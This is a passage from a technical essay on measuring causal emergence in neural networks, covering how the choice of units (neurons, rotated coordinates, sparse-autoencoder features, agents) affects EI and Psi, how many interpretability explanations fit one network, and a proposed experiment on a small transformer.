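In the original coordinates, this is the two-bit parity system, so Psi is 1 bit. After the rotation, either number alone determines V, which depends only on whether that number is 0. Psi therefore subtracts 1 bit for each coordinate and falls to −1 bit. EI doesn't change, because the rotation only relabels the states. With real-valued activations, however, a rotation can change even EI if the analyst bins each coordinate, because the bins then divide the possible states differently.

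Individual neurons are more plausible as natural units. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before applying it would usually change the result. Training might also create special axes in the residual stream, even though the architecture doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues describe evidence that some neurons have unusually large activations, which supports the view that individual neurons matter. Many researchers instead think networks store information along directions that involve many neurons.

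### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find such directions. It is trained to express each activation pattern as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many seem to correspond to recognisable concepts.

The features depend on the autoencoder's random starting values and the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain features missing from smaller ones, and that their features often break down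 into combinations of features from the smaller ones.

Changing the size of the dictionary can create a gain in EI from grouping states. Suppose a small dictionary has one "animal" feature that stays on or stays off. Its two states give an EI of 1 bit, which grouping can't improve. A larger dictionary splits the feature into ten species, and whenever an animal is present, the next species is random. There are now eleven states (ten species and "no animal"), and EI is h(1/11) = 0.44 bits. Grouping the species raises EI to 1 bit, but this gain of 0.56 bits comes from undoing the split that the larger dictionary introduced.

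### Tokens and whole agents

Some studies use units larger than a model's internal parts. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024) uses single tokens as the micro level and a sequence of tokens as the macro level. Its score is based on how much uncertainty falls at each level as the text passes through the model.

Groups of language models have a more obvious division into parts, since each agent produces its own messages. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl in which ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents were the micro-units, and the macro-variable for Psi was the difference between the total and the target. Psi was significantly above zero after a correction for bias.

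A positive Psi doesn't necessarily mean that the agents interacted. Suppose ten agents ignore one another, and each agent's successive guesses have a correlation of 0.9. If the guesses are normally distributed, the total carries 1.20 bits of information about its own next value. Each agent's guess carries 0.061 bits about that value, which adds up to 0.61 bits for the ten agents. Psi is therefore 1.20 − 0.61 = 0.59 bits.

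A study of agents needs a null model that preserves each agent's tendency to repeat itself. Riedl's robustness tests include one designed to account for this tendency, and they also use two measures of shared information and three choices of what to predict. These tests support the finding better than a positive Psi alone would, although the units were always whole agents.

A trained network can also serve as a model of another system. To find causal links between air pollution monitoring stations, Yang and colleagues applied their decomposition of EI to a network that forecasts air pollution. The relevant parts in this case are in the atmosphere, not in the network.

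### Many coarse explanations of one network

The choice of macro-partition has received more attention in mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of a simpler algorithm. Such an explanation is a kind of coarse-graining because it groups the network's activations into the values of a few high-level variables. It must be consistent with what the network computes.

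In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough to search exhaustively in two ways.

The first search found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves. It then found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

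The second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test each match, the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

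The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these counts, but only up to four gates.

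Rival explanations can have the same EI, in which case EI can't be used to choose between them. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate variables, but when all states are weighted equally, both have an EI of 1.5 bits from the inputs to the intermediate variables and 0.81 bits from those variables to the output.

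Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but less helpful for someone who claims to have found the network's natural scale, because that claim implies that rival descriptions are worse. The networks Méloux and colleagues studied are also tiny, and larger models trained on many tasks might allow fewer explanations. However, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

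A perfect match between two levels doesn't establish where each high-level variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this distinction and also requires each high-level variable to correspond to its own separate block of low-level variables.

### How flexible should the map be?

The XOR results involve groups of whole neurons. Many researchers instead transform the activations first, so that a high-level variable can correspond to a direction or a more complicated pattern. The transformation must be reversible, and the analyst then assigns some of the new variables to the algorithm and leaves the rest unused, much as in Zhang and Liu's method for learning a coarse-graining map.

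Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the transformation. This is because, when every input produces a different hidden state, a flexible enough transformation can recover the input from that state and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, so the transformation does the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

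They also demonstrated this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of the tests even though they couldn't do the task, so a perfect match can be worthless as evidence about a model.

Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise if the maps must be linear, so that each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. A linear map can't act as a lookup table for arbitrary answers, so a good match depends more on how the network itself organises information.

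A linear map may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly non-linear representations. At the time, however, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable that way, so restricting the map to linear ones seemed more reasonable for language models than for networks in general.

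Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so it has no effect. Another direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can treat a diagonal between the neuron's direction and the verb direction as a single variable.

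Suppose the extra neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, while the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The analyst replaces the value along the diagonal for a singular sentence about a man with the value from a singular sentence about a woman. This adds 2 to both coordinates, so the verb direction changes from −1 to 1 and the model produces a plural verb. Only the analyst's map connects gender to the verb, but the result makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

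In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues found that a standard search method using linear maps discovers such false features. Restricting the maps therefore makes a match more informative, but a match is still not sufficient evidence on its own. Applying the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network is a useful check. The 2025 study found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which suggests that the complexity of the map needed for a good match is evidence of what the network has learned.

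### An experiment on one small transformer

No published study appears to have measured causal emergence in the same trained network with several kinds of micro-unit. The work on heads and experts comes closest, but it used different units for different models. A small transformer would be enough for a direct comparison, especially if the task had a known answer.

For instance, researchers could train a model on sequences of numbers from 0 to 15 in which each new number is random except that it has the same parity as the number two places earlier. The model would take only the last two numbers as input, so there would be 256 possible contexts. They could then calculate the full transition matrix between contexts without any binning.

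At this level, an untrained model that guesses evenly would have an EI of 4 bits and an effectiveness of 0.5, because one of the two numbers always carries over to the next context. A perfectly trained model would have an EI of 5 bits and an effectiveness of 0.63. Grouping contexts by whether each number is odd or even would raise the trained model's effectiveness to 1 but lower its EI to 2 bits, and would leave the untrained model's effectiveness at 0.5.

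The macro-variable for Psi could be whether the sum of the last two numbers is odd or even, which never changes in a perfectly trained model. As in the parity system, Psi is 1 bit if the two numbers are the micro-units. The experiment would keep this macro-variable fixed and change only the units:

| Micro-unit | How to measure it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation | Number of bins |
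| Attention head | Norm of its output, or the whole output | Scaling of the output that leaves the computation unchanged |
| Residual-stream coordinate | Value | Random rotations, number of bins |
| Learned feature | Strength | Starting values and size of the dictionary |
| Layer | All its activations together | Which layer |

The internal units would need binning or added noise. If a coordinate of the residual stream had a different value in each of the 256 contexts, that coordinate alone would identify the context and predict the macro-variable perfectly. With 64 such coordinates, Psi would be 1 − 64 = −63 bits, whatever the network had learned. If instead a whole layer is the only unit and the macro-variable is a function of its state, Psi can't be positive.

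The random rotations would be the most informative part of the experiment, because they change the units without changing the computation. If Psi had the same sign for nearly all of them, the sign wouldn't depend on the model's original axes. If the sign often changed from one rotation to another, a result from the original axes would reveal little about the model unless there was a separate reason to prefer those axes. Repeating the comparison with several training runs and with untrained models would show how much of any difference between units comes from learning.
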